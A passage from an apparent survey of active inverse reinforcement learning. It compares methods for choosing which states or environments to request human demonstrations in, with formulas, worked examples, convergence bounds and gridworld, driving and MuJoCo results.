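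In the 441-cell grid, this method fell behind Active Sampling at a discount factor of 0.99 but was ahead again at 0.999, which surprised Cohn and colleagues. When the discount factor is that high, the penalty for passing near a puddle on the way matters little compared with the reward for staying in the best place, and the method concentrated its questions around that place.

Computing time mattered more in their simulated driving task, where the learner had 1,000 candidate rewards for colliding with, tailgating or trailing other cars. There were infinitely many states, so both methods scored a random sample of them. Active Sampling scored a state about 200 times faster than value of information did, and it found better questions when the learner had less than about three seconds to choose. With more time, Active Sampling stopped improving and value of information overtook it. Their hybrid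 used Active Sampling to rank 16 random states, then scored them in that order with value of information until time ran out. It matched or beat both methods at every time limit.

Calculating the value of information requires a new plan for every possible answer, which Bajgar and colleagues consider too much computation when the answers are whole trajectories. With five actions to choose from at each of five steps, there are 3,125 possible action sequences from each starting state.

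### Where the policy could lose most

ActiveVaR, which Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, takes the stakes into account without simulating any answers. It takes the policy $\pi$ that is optimal for the most probable reward and asks about the state from which that policy might lose most. The score is the value at risk, a quantile of the loss:

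$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(s)=\min\big\{v: P\big(V^{*}_\theta(s)-V^{\pi}_\theta(s)\le v \mid h\big)\ge \alpha\big\}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.95$, the loss exceeds the value at risk with probability at most 5%. The learner samples rewards from the posterior, works out how much $\pi$ would lose from each state under each sample, and sorts the losses. This adds little computation because the sampling procedure has already found the optimal values. At the junction, the robot has a 30% chance of losing 1, so the value at risk is 1. It is zero in the corridor and the lift.

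Brown and colleagues illustrate the difference between ActiveVaR and Active Sampling with a small grid of coloured cells. After its first question, Active Sampling asked about another state beside a blue cell, because the person's action there was still uncertain. But every route from that side of the grid passed through blue, so the answer could not have improved the policy. ActiveVaR instead asked about a state next to a yellow cell that the policy could avoid.

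In random grids of 64 cells, ActiveVaR reduced the average loss faster than Active Sampling or random questions. Brown and colleagues also tested critiques, in which the robot shows a trajectory and the person marks the good and bad parts. ARC, an earlier method that maximises information gain about the reward, learned more from each critique but took 866 seconds to choose one, compared with 0.01 seconds for ActiveVaR. ActiveVaR's advantage over random critiques was small in these grids, where rewards were dense and almost any question was informative. With sparse rewards, random questions needed on average 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to bring the worst loss below 0.01.

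Brown and colleagues' driving test provides weaker evidence. They gave the demonstrations themselves by driving a simulated car on a three-lane road, and as they gave more, ActiveVaR's questions moved towards rare situations that the demonstrations had not covered. The questions look sensible, but the task had no known true reward, so Brown and colleagues could not measure how much the questions helped.

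In the table-setting test, a robot learned either to place a vase in the centre of a table, clear of four other objects, or to put a spoon in a bowl among six distractors. For each question, the robot generated 50 random arrangements of the objects and asked for a demonstration in the one with the highest value at risk, measured as the distance between its own placement and the person's. Over 100 trials, this led to smaller errors than asking about random arrangements. The value at risk stayed above the actual worst error and got closer to it with more demonstrations. The demonstrations were synthetic, but Brown and colleagues then tried the learned rewards on a real robot.

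ActiveVaR has two weaknesses of its own. At $\alpha = 0.95$, a loss with a probability of 4% has no effect on the score, however large the loss is. The method can also select a state too early in a trajectory. In an example by Bajgar and colleagues, one action in the first state gives a reward of 2 and the other gives −2. Both lead to a second state, where the rewards are 10 and −10. The learner doesn't know which action is better in either state. The wrong choice lowers the reward by 4 in the first state and by 20 in the second. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value at risk is $4 + 0.9\times 20 = 22$ from the first state and 20 from the second, so ActiveVaR selects the first state. If the learner is equally likely to start in either state, an exact demonstration in the first state reduces its expected regret from 10.5 to 9.5, while one in the second would reduce it to 1.

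### Whole trajectories and the jail

Active Sampling, value of information and ActiveVaR were all designed mainly for questions about single actions. In driving, it is more natural for a person to drive for a while in a simulator than to label a large set of unrelated snapshots. Sehee Kweon, Himchan Hwang and Frank Park therefore proposed a method in 2023 that asks for whole trajectories. As Bajgar and colleagues describe it, the method chooses the starting state $s_0$ with the highest value of

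$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\hat\pi}\Big[\sum_{s_t\in\tau}H\big(\hat\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\,\Big|\,s_0\Big],$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the person's predicted policy, averaged over the posterior, and $\tau$ is a trajectory that follows it. The score adds up how unpredictable the person's actions are along the way.

An action can be unpredictable even when observing it would teach the learner nothing. In the broken lift, the manager is equally likely to press any of the five buttons, so the entropy of the action is 2.32 bits, compared with 0.93 bits at the junction. A robot that chooses the situation with the highest entropy therefore asks about the lift. The answer doesn't change the posterior, so the scores stay the same and the robot keeps asking about the lift forever.

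Bajgar and colleagues built a 36-cell gridworld to show this failure. It has a goal worth 100 and cells of mud, water and lava whose penalties the learner must discover. One corner is a "jail" that the agent can never leave, where every action has the same effect. Kweon's method selected the jail for every demonstration and learned nothing useful. The jail is artificial, but the method also got stuck after about 50 questions in random grids without one, where it kept returning to states with several similarly good actions.

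Information gain about the reward avoids this trap. The manager's choice of button would be just as unpredictable if the robot already knew the reward, so the lift scores zero. Bajgar and colleagues use this score for trajectories under the name Reward-EIG:

$$\mathrm{IG}_\theta(s_0)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\mid h}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\mid\theta,s_0}\big[\log p(\tau\mid\theta,s_0)-\log p(\tau\mid s_0,h)\big].$$

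Reward-EIG suits cases where the goal is to learn the reward itself, because a learner using this criterion will ask for precise penalties even for lava that it already knows to avoid.

### Information about the policy's mistakes

PAC-EIG, the main method in the same paper, targets information about mistakes in the learner's current policy. The goal is a policy that is probably approximately correct (PAC), meaning that its regret is below a tolerance $\varepsilon$ with posterior probability at least $1-\delta$.

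Bajgar and colleagues show that seeking information about the policy's total regret can fail. Suppose action $a_0$ is worth 0, while one of $a_1$ and $a_2$ is worth 50 and the other −100, with equal probability. A learner that maximises expected value takes $a_0$. Its regret is exactly 50 in both cases, so it has no uncertainty about regret to resolve and makes no query to find out which of the other two actions is the good one.

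PAC-EIG avoids this by comparing the policy's action with each alternative separately. For each state $s$ and action $a$, the immediate regret is

$$R(s,a)=\max\{0,\;Q^{*}(s,a)-Q^{*}(s,\pi(s))\}.$$

In the example, $R(s,a_1)$ is either 50 or 0, and the learner can find out which. The method then sorts each immediate regret into one of three classes:

- "correct" if it is zero;
- "approximately correct" if it is above zero but below $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$;
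- "not correct" if it is $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$ or more.

The factor $1-\gamma$ allows for mistakes that add up along a trajectory, because a policy that loses less than $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$ at every step loses less than $\varepsilon$ in total. The middle class separates the other two. If an alternative is only very slightly better than the policy's action, a noisy person behaves almost as if the two were equal, so the cases are hard to tell apart from a demonstration.

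PAC-EIG chooses the starting state whose trajectory is expected to give the most information about $E$, the list of classes for every state and action. The scores for the three places in the office compare as follows, with a tolerance below 1 for PAC-EIG.

| Score | Corridor | Junction | Broken lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Sampling with a noisy policy (bits) | 1 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Value of information | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |
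| Value at risk, 95% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Kweon's action entropy (bits) | 0.47 | 0.93 | 2.32 |
| Reward-EIG (bits) | 0.015 | 0.40 | 0 |
| PAC-EIG (bits) | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |

Reward-EIG also starts with the junction, because the manager mostly keeps left in the corridor whichever gap is correct, so one answer there gives little information about the gap. Once the robot is nearly sure about the junction, Reward-EIG moves on to the corridor, but PAC-EIG never does.

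To estimate the score, the learner draws sample $Q^*$ functions from the posterior and works out $E$ for each one. It then simulates trajectories and checks how much more likely each one is when $E$ is known, averaging the person's action probabilities over all samples with the same $E$. This can be a problem in larger environments. A grid of 64 cells with five actions has 256 classes to fill in, and Bajgar and colleagues used about 250 samples there, so early on few samples are likely to have the same $E$. If none do, knowing $E$ identifies the sample, and the estimate becomes the same as Reward-EIG's. The published version suggests considering only states near the trajectory, which would reduce the problem.

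### A bound on the number of demonstrations

Bajgar and colleagues prove that PAC-EIG cannot get stuck as Kweon's method does. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, known dynamics, and a Boltzmann-rational person whose $\beta$ the learner knows. The guarantee also concerns probabilities under the learner's posterior, so its reliability depends on the prior.

Suppose no policy meets the PAC target yet. Any policy then has a probability above $\delta$ of losing at least $\varepsilon$. A loss that large requires a state where the policy's action has an immediate regret of at least $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$, so in at least one of the $|S|$ states the probability of such a mistake is $\delta/|S|$ or more. While it is asking questions, PAC-EIG works with the policy that takes the action most likely to be best in each state, which means that this action is also correct with a probability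 of at least $1/|A|$. The person would behave differently in the two cases, so a demonstration from that state yields at least a certain minimum of information. The learner's initial uncertainty about $E$ is finite, so it must eventually reach the target. The expected number of demonstrations is at most

$$\frac{4\log(3)\,|A|^3(|A|-1)^4|S|^2}{\delta\,\big(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\big)^2}.$$

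The bound is far too loose for planning. For a grid of 100 cells with five actions, $\beta=4$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$, it is about nine trillion demonstrations. In an experiment with these settings, a variant of PAC-EIG reached the target within 50 demonstrations. Bajgar and colleagues don't claim that the bound is tight, and they consider it more important that learning continues until the policy meets the target.

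### How the methods compare in gridworlds

Bajgar and colleagues compared the methods using simulated experts on three kinds of gridworld, with 16 random instances of each. In the jail gridworld, both PAC-EIG and Reward-EIG found an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in every instance.

In the 100-cell grids, every task began in one of two states, so much of the grid was irrelevant. Here the best method was a variant of PAC-EIG that multiplies each immediate regret by the policy's occupancy of the state, so mistakes in rarely visited states count for less. It reduced the true regret to zero within 50 questions. Plain PAC-EIG did about as well as Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR, which suggests that the improvement came from the occupancy weights.

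In the 64-cell grids, where tasks could begin anywhere, PAC-EIG and Reward-EIG both beat Active Sampling and Kweon's method and performed about as well as ActiveVaR. PAC-EIG had no clear advantage over Reward-EIG, even in regret. Bajgar and colleagues conclude that learning about the reward and learning about the policy's regret go together when every state matters. PAC-EIG and Reward-EIG may also have behaved alike because too few samples had the same $E$.

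These results give a designer little reason to replace ActiveVaR when tasks can start anywhere and single actions are enough. Bajgar and colleagues call ActiveVaR a strong option despite their counterexample. Their own method has a stronger case when the policy will use only a small part of the environment, or when the designer wants a guarantee that learning won't stall.

### When the learner must find its own way

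All these methods assume that the learner knows the dynamics and can ask about any state. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) drops both assumptions. Its learner starts each episode in the same state and must reach any other state before asking about it. At each step, it observes where its action leads and what the person would have done.

A person's advice is hard to interpret without knowledge of the environment's dynamics. In Lindner and colleagues' illustration, four paths lead to different objects, and the person recommends the path to a carrot. The person may prefer the treasure at the end of another path but know that it is very difficult to reach. The learner can't tell whether this is the case until it has explored that path.

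Their algorithm, AceIRL, keeps no prior or posterior. It tracks how far the estimated reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ could be from a reward that fits the person's true policy and the true dynamics:

$$C^h(s,a)=(H-h)\,R_{\max}\min\Big(1,\;2\sqrt{2\ell^h(s,a)/n^h(s,a)}\Big).$$

$H$ is the length of an episode, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $n^h(s,a)$ is the number of visits by the learner, and $\ell^h(s,a)$ grows only logarithmically with that number. AceIRL Greedy, a simple version of the algorithm, explores where the total of this uncertainty is largest.

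The full version improves on this by predicting how much each exploration policy would reduce the uncertainty over the next batch of episodes, instead of looking only at the uncertainty so far. It also ignores uncertainty that affects only clearly bad policies. It keeps a set of plausibly optimal policies, whose value under the current estimates is within a margin of the best, and narrows the margin as the estimates improve. It then explores with the policy that minimises the largest predicted error over this set, and it can find that policy by convex optimisation.

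For $S$ states and $A$ actions, AceIRL needs at most on the order of $H^5R_{\max}^2SA/\varepsilon^2$ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Lindner and colleagues prove the same bound for a learner that can sample any state on demand, so having to travel to states doesn't worsen the worst-case guarantee. The full version of AceIRL has a better bound when the best actions are clearly better than the rest.

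Having to travel to states to sample them still made a large difference in practice. In the four-path environment, AceIRL needed about 10,800 samples to bring regret below 40% of its maximum, while a learner that could sample any state needed about 1,900. Random exploration needed about 17,800, and AceIRL Greedy, which heads for the greatest uncertainty, needed about 24,200. In some other environments, AceIRL did no better than random exploration. AceIRL reduces the total number of samples, but every sample includes the person's recommended action, so it cannot explore on its own and ask the person only in the states where advice matters.

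### Beyond small grids

The Bayesian methods need samples from the posterior over rewards or $Q^*$ functions, and drawing them takes most of the computing time. In Bajgar and colleagues' 100-cell grids, the sampling took about five minutes for each new demonstration, while scoring the possible questions took almost no time. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the sampling with a neural network that learns an approximate posterior. The method, QVIRL, represents the optimal values $Q^*$ as correlated Gaussian variables and derives the reward from them:

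$$R(s,a)=Q^{*}(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'}Q^{*}(s',a')\big].$$

Computing $Q^*$ from a reward requires solving a planning problem, but the reverse takes only one step. The maximum of several Gaussian variables isn't Gaussian, so QVIRL approximates it with a Gaussian of similar mean and variance.

A method that uses its uncertainty to choose questions needs accurate uncertainty estimates. In 100 random grids of 64 cells, QVIRL's 90% intervals contained the true reward 90% of the time, compared with only 52% for those of AVRIL, an earlier neural method. AVRIL keeps a single estimate of $Q^*$, which makes it overconfident about the reward.

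The difference between QVIRL and AVRIL also appeared in active learning. Bajgar and colleagues used Reward-EIG to choose up to 30 starting states in random gridworlds, with five-step demonstrations from each. QVIRL learned almost as well as ValueWalk, a slow sampling method used as the reference, while AVRIL stopped improving after ten questions.

They also tested QVIRL on Lunar Lander, a simulation with continuous states in which a spacecraft has to land safely. The learner began with one expert trajectory and then chose where to ask for ten-step demonstrations. Over ten runs, both Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR did substantially better than random choice, which was the only comparison because no reference method could handle a problem of this size.

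The learner also chose from only 100 candidate states, all taken from the expert's own trajectories, so it could not ask about situations that a competent pilot would never get into but a learner that makes mistakes may well reach. ActiveVaR has a further difficulty with QVIRL because it depends on the tail of the posterior, where QVIRL's approximation seems to be weaker. When Bajgar and colleagues optimised policies for the worst 10% of outcomes in the gridworlds, QVIRL's policy scored about 50 on that measure and ValueWalk's about 62. They did not test PAC-EIG with QVIRL, and PAC-EIG's convergence proof does not cover continuous states.

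## Choosing the environment in which the person acts

The methods so far choose where in an environment the person acts, but they don't change the environment. Some rewards lead to the same behaviour there, so the learner can't tell them apart however many demonstrations it collects, as with the driver on ordinary mornings. A learner that can close a road, move a wall or offer a bonus can create a situation in which the remaining candidate rewards lead to different behaviour.

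### Seven tasks for any number of states

Amin and colleagues prove how much a learner can gain if it can choose any environment and any task reward. Adding a constant to the reward changes nothing, so they fix the reward of one reference state at 0. The person's reward for every other state lies between −1 and 1. The learner always uses the same environment, in which the person can either stay in their current state or move to the reference state, which they cannot leave.

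Staying in state $s$ earns $\theta(s)+R(s)$ at every step, while the reference state earns 0. If the person stays, then $\theta(s)\ge -R(s)$, and if they leave, then $\theta(s)\le -R(s)$. The learner chooses $R$, so it can set $-R(s)$ to the midpoint of the remaining range for $\theta(s)$ and halve that range with each task. For a state that is worth 0.3 to the person, the search runs as follows.

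| Task | Task reward $R(s)$ | Total reward for staying | Choice | Remaining range for $\theta(s)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | stay | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.2 | leave | 0 to 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.25 | 0.05 | stay | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 4 | −0.375 | −0.075 | leave | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 5 | −0.3125 | −0.0125 | leave | 0.25 to 0.3125 |
| 6 | −0.2813 | 0.0188 | stay | 0.2813 to 0.3125 |
| 7 | −0.2969 | 0.0031 | stay | 0.2969 to 0.3125 |

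The midpoint of the last range is 0.305. After seven tasks the error is at most 1/128, or about 0.008, whatever the true reward is. The number of states doesn't matter, because $R$ can take a different value in each state, so every task advances all the searches at once. In general, the learner needs on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ tasks to bring every error below $\varepsilon$.

The person has a lot of work to do even though there are few tasks, because each demonstration is a complete policy. With 1,000 states besides the reference state, the person makes 7,000 choices. The person must also never make a mistake. In the second task, leaving at once is only 0.02 better than staying for one more step if $\gamma = 0.9$. A Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta = 10$ would stay 45% of the time, and after that mistake the search could never return an estimate below 0.5.

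The learner can also identify the person's reward by changing only the dynamics, without using task rewards. Amin and Singh's algorithm first finds the person's favourite state with a knockout tournament, in which each environment lets the person choose between the two states in every pair, and finds the least favourite state in the same way. Then, in each remaining state, it offers the person a choice between staying and a gamble that leads to the best state with some probability and to the worst state otherwise. Chajewska and colleagues asked patients the same kind of lottery question. A binary search on the probability gives each state's reward on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. With 1,000 states, 26 environments bring every error below 0.01.

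Few designers could build these environments. A maze designer, for example, can add walls but cannot make a step taken in one corner end in the opposite corner.

### A limited menu of environments

For a learner that has to choose from a fixed menu, Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule. Each observed policy shrinks the feasible set $\mathcal F$, and the rule selects the environment that guarantees the largest fall in its volume:

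$$\max_{E}\;\min_{\pi}\;\big[\mathrm{Vol}(\mathcal F)-\mathrm{Vol}(\mathcal F_{E,\pi})\big].$$

Here $\pi$ ranges over the policies that the person might show in environment $E$, and $\mathcal F_{E,\pi}$ contains the rewards that remain after the learner sees $\pi$. The volume removed is submodular, since an environment rules out fewer rewards when earlier ones have already ruled out many. Amin and Singh use this property to show that if the best possible strategy is guaranteed to remove some volume with $n$ environments, the greedy rule comes within $\varepsilon$ of that volume with $n\ln(V/\varepsilon)$ environments, where $V$ is the starting volume. When $\varepsilon$ is 1% of $V$, the greedy rule may need about 4.6 times as many environments as the best strategy.

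The guarantee is weaker than it sounds when there are many states. In a maze of 100 cells, halving the range of seven rewards removes 99% of the volume but leaves the other 93 rewards as uncertain as before. Volume also doesn't measure how much the remaining uncertainty matters for decisions. In the driver example, the rule would lengthen the roadworks until the driver's choice of route halved the remaining range of $\theta_s$, even if the car will never meet roadworks that long.

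The greedy rule still worked well in the mazes where learning from a single maze had left an error above 5. For each round, Amin and Singh drew ten random mazes and estimated the volumes from 1,000 sampled rewards. After 25 mazes, the largest error in any cell was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. The greedy rule reached that error after 16 mazes and was still improving at 25, while the random methods had levelled off. These results assume that the person reveals a complete policy in each maze.

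### When two environments are enough

A learner may not need many environments if the person acts noisily. Rolland and colleagues consider maximum-causal-entropy experts whose rewards depend on the state and the action. Observing such an expert in one environment leaves the reward undetermined by one number per state, because potential shaping changes the reward without changing the expert's behavior. Observing the expert in a second environment can remove this ambiguity.

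Suppose a person in room A or B can stay there or walk to the other room, and $\gamma=0.9$. Reward X is zero everywhere. Reward Y gives 0.9 for leaving A, −1 for leaving B, −0.1 for staying in B and 0 for staying in A. Y is a pure shaping term, so a person with Y behaves exactly like a person with X. If the door jams half the time, the person with X still doesn't care what happens, but the person with Y keeps trying the door in A because each failed attempt also earns 0.9. Observing the person once at the jammed door is therefore enough to distinguish the two rewards.

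Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch gave a general condition for this in 2021, which Rolland and colleagues restate in a form that a designer can check. Let $T^i_a$ be the table of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$, and let $\gamma_i$ be the discount factor there. The two policies determine the reward up to a constant if and only if

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_{|A|}} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_{|A|}}\end{pmatrix}=2|S|-1.$$

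There are $2|S|$ unknown numbers, one for each state in each environment. Because the reward is the same in both environments, each state and action gives one equation. The rank is the number of unknowns these equations determine, and the one left over is the constant. For the two rooms, the rank is 3, as the condition requires. The condition is easier to satisfy if the designer can describe the reward with a few known features instead of a separate number for every state and action.

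Rolland and colleagues also prove that no number of environments is enough to identify the reward if part of the state evolves independently of everything else, including the person's actions. The weather is an example. A driver may enjoy sunshine, but this doesn't affect their choice of route, so the learner can't infer it from the driving. Not knowing it does no harm as long as nobody can change the weather.

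The rank condition gives only a yes-or-no answer, which small errors in the estimated dynamics can change. In 2024, Andreas Schlaginhaufen and Maryam Kamgarpour replaced it with a measure of how different two environments are. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result. Each environment has a set of directions in which the reward can change without affecting behaviour, and the measure consists of the angles between two such sets. If all the angles are small, a reward learned in one environment transfers to the other. One angle is always zero because adding a constant to the reward doesn't affect behaviour in any environment. If the second-smallest angle is large enough, demonstrations in both environments give a reward that transfers to any dynamics.

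These results show which pairs of environments would be enough with unlimited demonstrations, but not which environment to use next when each demonstration takes the person time.

### Where the current estimate would do worst

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the next environment by its stakes. For each environment $T$ on the menu $\mathcal T$, they find the policy with the lowest average regret under the posterior. They then ask for a demonstration in the environment where even that policy has the most regret:

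$$\max_{T\in\mathcal T}\;\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb E_{\theta\mid h}\big[V^{*}_{\theta,T}-V^{\pi}_{\theta,T}\big].$$

Suppose the driver is equally likely to have $\theta_s=-1$ or $\theta_s=-4$. On an ordinary morning the ring road is best for both, so the score is 0. When the ring road takes four steps, the best compromise is to queue, which loses 0.05 if the dislike is mild ($\theta_s=-1$), so the score is about 0.03. When it takes nine steps, the school route is best for both, so the score is 0. The rule therefore selects the morning with the four-step queue for the driver's demonstration.

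The inner minimum equals the value of learning the reward exactly before acting in that environment. If it is zero for every environment on the menu, the average reward under the posterior gives an optimal policy in each of them, and the learner can stop. But the score measures only how much not knowing the reward matters in an environment, not how much a demonstration there would reveal or whether another environment would reveal the same thing more clearly.

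Kleine Buening and colleagues tried the rule in a small maze with three goals worth 1 each and strips of lava worth −1. The learner could place obstacles and saw two demonstrations in each maze. After three mazes it had located all three goals and most of the lava. In a fixed maze the expert always went to the nearest goal, so the learner never found the others. The learner also did not find all the goals from three random mazes. This comparison is only illustrative, because other random mazes might have done better.

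For larger problems, Kleine Buening and colleagues combine the rule with adversarial IRL, which trains a neural network to represent the reward. This method gives no posterior, so the learner estimates a separate reward from each environment's demonstrations and treats these estimates as equally likely. The learner also fits one reward to all the demonstrations together, then looks for the environment where acting on that joint reward does worst when judged by the separate estimates. Some of the differences between the separate estimates may come from unstable training, which they report, rather than from real uncertainty about the reward.

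They tested this version in a continuous maze and on three simulated bodies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The menu had 20 environments with different walls, gravity or body parts, and the test used ten others. Every method learned from 50 demonstrations. Scores are scaled so that 100 is the expert's performance and 0 is the performance of random actions.

| Test environments | Chosen by the rule | Chosen at random | One environment | Copied actions, one environment |
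|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 | 22 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 | −6 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 | −14 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 | 130 |

Using several environments was better than using one in nearly every case, but choosing them carefully helped less consistently. With Hopper and HalfCheetah, choosing at random did as well as the rule within the margin of error. With Swimmer, a policy that copied the expert's actions did far better than any learned reward, apparently because the same movements work whatever the gravity or body shape.

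### The sensitivity of the best policy

Villin and colleagues look for environments that are both informative and important for transfer. They assume known features $\phi$, a reward that is a weighted sum $\langle\theta,\phi(s,a)\rangle$, and a maximum-causal-entropy expert. A known coefficient $\eta$ plays the same role as $\beta$. They seek a reward that minimizes the largest regret over all environments on the menu $\mathcal P$.

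Their main tool is the curvature of the optimal value,

$$\mathcal H_P(\theta)=\nabla^2_\theta V^{*}_P(\theta),$$

where $V^{*}_P(\theta)$ is the highest value that anyone with reward $\theta$ can achieve in environment $P$, including a bonus for varied behaviour. The slope of this value with respect to $\theta$ equals the expected feature totals along the best policy's trajectories. The curvature is the rate at which those totals change as the reward changes, so it measures how sensitive the best policy is to the reward.

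Suppose a person with $\eta=10$ chooses once between an option worth $\theta$ and an option worth 0. If $p$ is the probability of taking the first option, the curvature is $\eta\,p(1-p)$. It is 2.5 when $\theta=0$ and the person is indifferent, 0.45 when $\theta=0.3$, and only 0.0005 when $\theta=1$ and the choice is almost certain. The learner would need over five times as many demonstrations at $\theta=0.3$ as at $\theta=0$ to estimate $\theta$ equally well. If the learner could raise the value of the other option to 0.3 when $\theta=0.3$, the person would be indifferent again and the curvature would return to 2.5. The binary search does much the same when it tests the midpoint of the remaining range.

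Curvature also determines how much loss an error in the learned reward causes. If the learned reward differs from the true one by a small amount $u$, the learned policy loses about $\tfrac12 u^\top\mathcal H_P u$ in environment $P$. Errors in directions with no curvature, such as potential shaping and changes to the reward in unreachable states, cause no loss in $P$.

### Choosing the next environment

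After each round, the learner fits one reward to all the demonstrations. For each environment, it computes the gap between the highest value achievable under a candidate reward and the reward that the expert's trajectories collected, and it picks the candidate with the smallest total gap. It ignores changes in directions that an environment cannot reveal, so that chance variation in the demonstrations doesn't shift the estimate in those directions.

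The information so far is the sum of the curvatures of the environments used, $\mathcal H_k=\sum_{i\le k}\mathcal H_{P_i}$. The learner is fairly certain about the reward in directions where this sum is large and uncertain where it is small. Villin and colleagues score each environment by the largest ratio between its own curvature and the information so far:

$$g_k(P)=\max_{v\in U}\frac{v^\top\mathcal H_P\,v}{v^\top\mathcal H_k\,v}.$$

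$U$ contains every direction that at least one available environment can reveal. Under the rule, the person gives the next demonstration in the environment with the highest score.

Suppose the reward has two parts, and the learner has 10 units of information about the first and 1 unit about the second. Environment A adds 5 units about the first part, and environment B adds 2 units about the second. A scores $5/10=0.5$ and B scores $2/1=2$, so the rule chooses B, although A has more curvature overall. The learner now has 3 units about the second part, so B scores $2/3$, which is still higher than A's score, and the rule chooses B again. That raises the 3 units to 5, B's score falls to $2/5=0.4$, and the rule chooses A next.

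With high probability, the regret in environment $P$ is also at most this same score, $g_k(P)$, times a factor that is the same for all environments. The environment to which the reward might transfer worst is therefore also the one where a demonstration is most informative. Unlike the volume rule, this rule ignores differences that do not affect the best policy in any available environment.

The learner doesn't know the true reward, so it has to calculate the curvatures from its current estimate, which is unreliable at first. The full method therefore starts with a warm-up phase that cycles through the menu in order (a round-robin) until the learner has a minimum amount of information in every direction in $U$. The active rule then takes over.

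### What the transfer bound guarantees

After $n$ rounds with $m$ demonstrations each, the regret in every environment on the menu is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most a constant times

$$\frac{d_\star\,d_U\,\log(nm)\,\log(\eta d_\star nm/\delta)}{nm}.$$

Here $d_U$ is the number of dimensions of $U$, and $d_\star$ is a related number that also reflects how much the expert's trajectories vary by chance. The bound holds if the warm-up takes no more than half the rounds and $m$ is not too large. Doubling the number of demonstrations roughly halves the bound. The bound doesn't grow with the number of environments on the menu, though a larger menu can lengthen the warm-up. The corresponding bound for round-robin has the number of environments in place of $d_U$.

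In an environment outside the menu, the regret has a further term on the order of $g_\perp(P)B_\theta^2$. Here $B_\theta$ is the largest possible size of the reward weights, and $g_\perp(P)$ is the curvature of the new environment in directions that nothing on the menu reveals. Suppose the school street is closed on every available morning. No demonstration can show what the driver thinks of that street, and the car may choose the wrong route on the day it opens. More demonstrations on those mornings don't reduce this bias, so the designer has to add a morning when the street is open.

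Assuming the wrong $\eta$ for the expert causes another lasting error, and the extra regret grows with the square of the relative error in $\eta$. The theory does not cover experts who never make mistakes, because identifying the reward depends on the expert's noise. The learner can approximate such experts with a large $\eta$, but some of the theory's constants grow with $\eta$.

The guarantee also requires a long warm-up. Its exact length depends on the unknown reward, but the formula gives a minimum. For the settings in Villin and colleagues' experiments (100-step trajectories and $\eta = 20$), the minimum is more than four million rounds. The experiments had 100 rounds, so the guarantee does not apply to them.

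The bounds also give no reason to expect the active rule to beat round-robin in these experiments. The active rule has the better bound only when the menu has more environments than $U$ has dimensions. With five actions, a single environment where the expert can reach every state reveals four differences in reward per state, and several different environments together can reveal everything except the constant. $U$ therefore has roughly 80 to 99 dimensions in the tests with 20 states and ten environments, and roughly 200 to 244 in the tests with 49 cells and 100 mazes. Both ranges exceed the number of environments, so the case for the active rule rests on its performance in the tests.

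### When choosing the environment helped

Villin and colleagues built menus of ten random environments with controlled angles between their hidden directions. When the environments were equivalent, all methods did about equally well, because every environment revealed the same things. When all pairs differed to a similar degree, the active rule chose environments almost evenly, as round-robin does. The active rule helped most on menus that mixed similar and very different environments, where it concentrated on those that had much in common with the rest and on the most isolated one.

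They then tested the rewards learned after 100 demonstrations in 1,000 new environments. The figures are the worst regret times 100, averaged over 20 runs.

| Method | Evenly different menu | Mixed menu |
|---|---|---|
| Active rule from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active rule after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues' rule | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Round-robin | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
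| Actions copied from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

On the mixed menu, round-robin used all ten environments and learned a reward that performed barely better than copying the expert's actions from one of them. The active rule reduced the worst regret by about a third compared with round-robin. On the evenly different menu, most of the improvement came from using several environments rather than one.

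The variant without a warm-up did best, although the theory requires one. The two-phase version in the table spent a third of its demonstrations on the warm-up, which raised the worst regret on the mixed menus by about 15%. Regret kept rising as the warm-up's share grew. Villin and colleagues suggest that the active rule may already start by choosing environments that cover new directions, which is what the warm-up is meant to do.

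The difference was larger in mazes. Each menu had 100 mazes of 49 cells each, with the same three goals but different walls. Without a warm-up, the active rule needed 20 demonstrations to reach the worst regret that round-robin reached with 100, after using every maze once. The version with a warm-up caught up with the one without after about 60 demonstrations. Regret was measured on the mazes on the menu, so this result doesn't show how the rules would perform on new ones.

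Villin and colleagues also tried choosing all the environments in advance, which would suit a person who is available only once. To do this, the learner calculates the curvatures as if the reward were zero. This method worked nearly as well as the active rule on the random environments but did worse than round-robin in the mazes.

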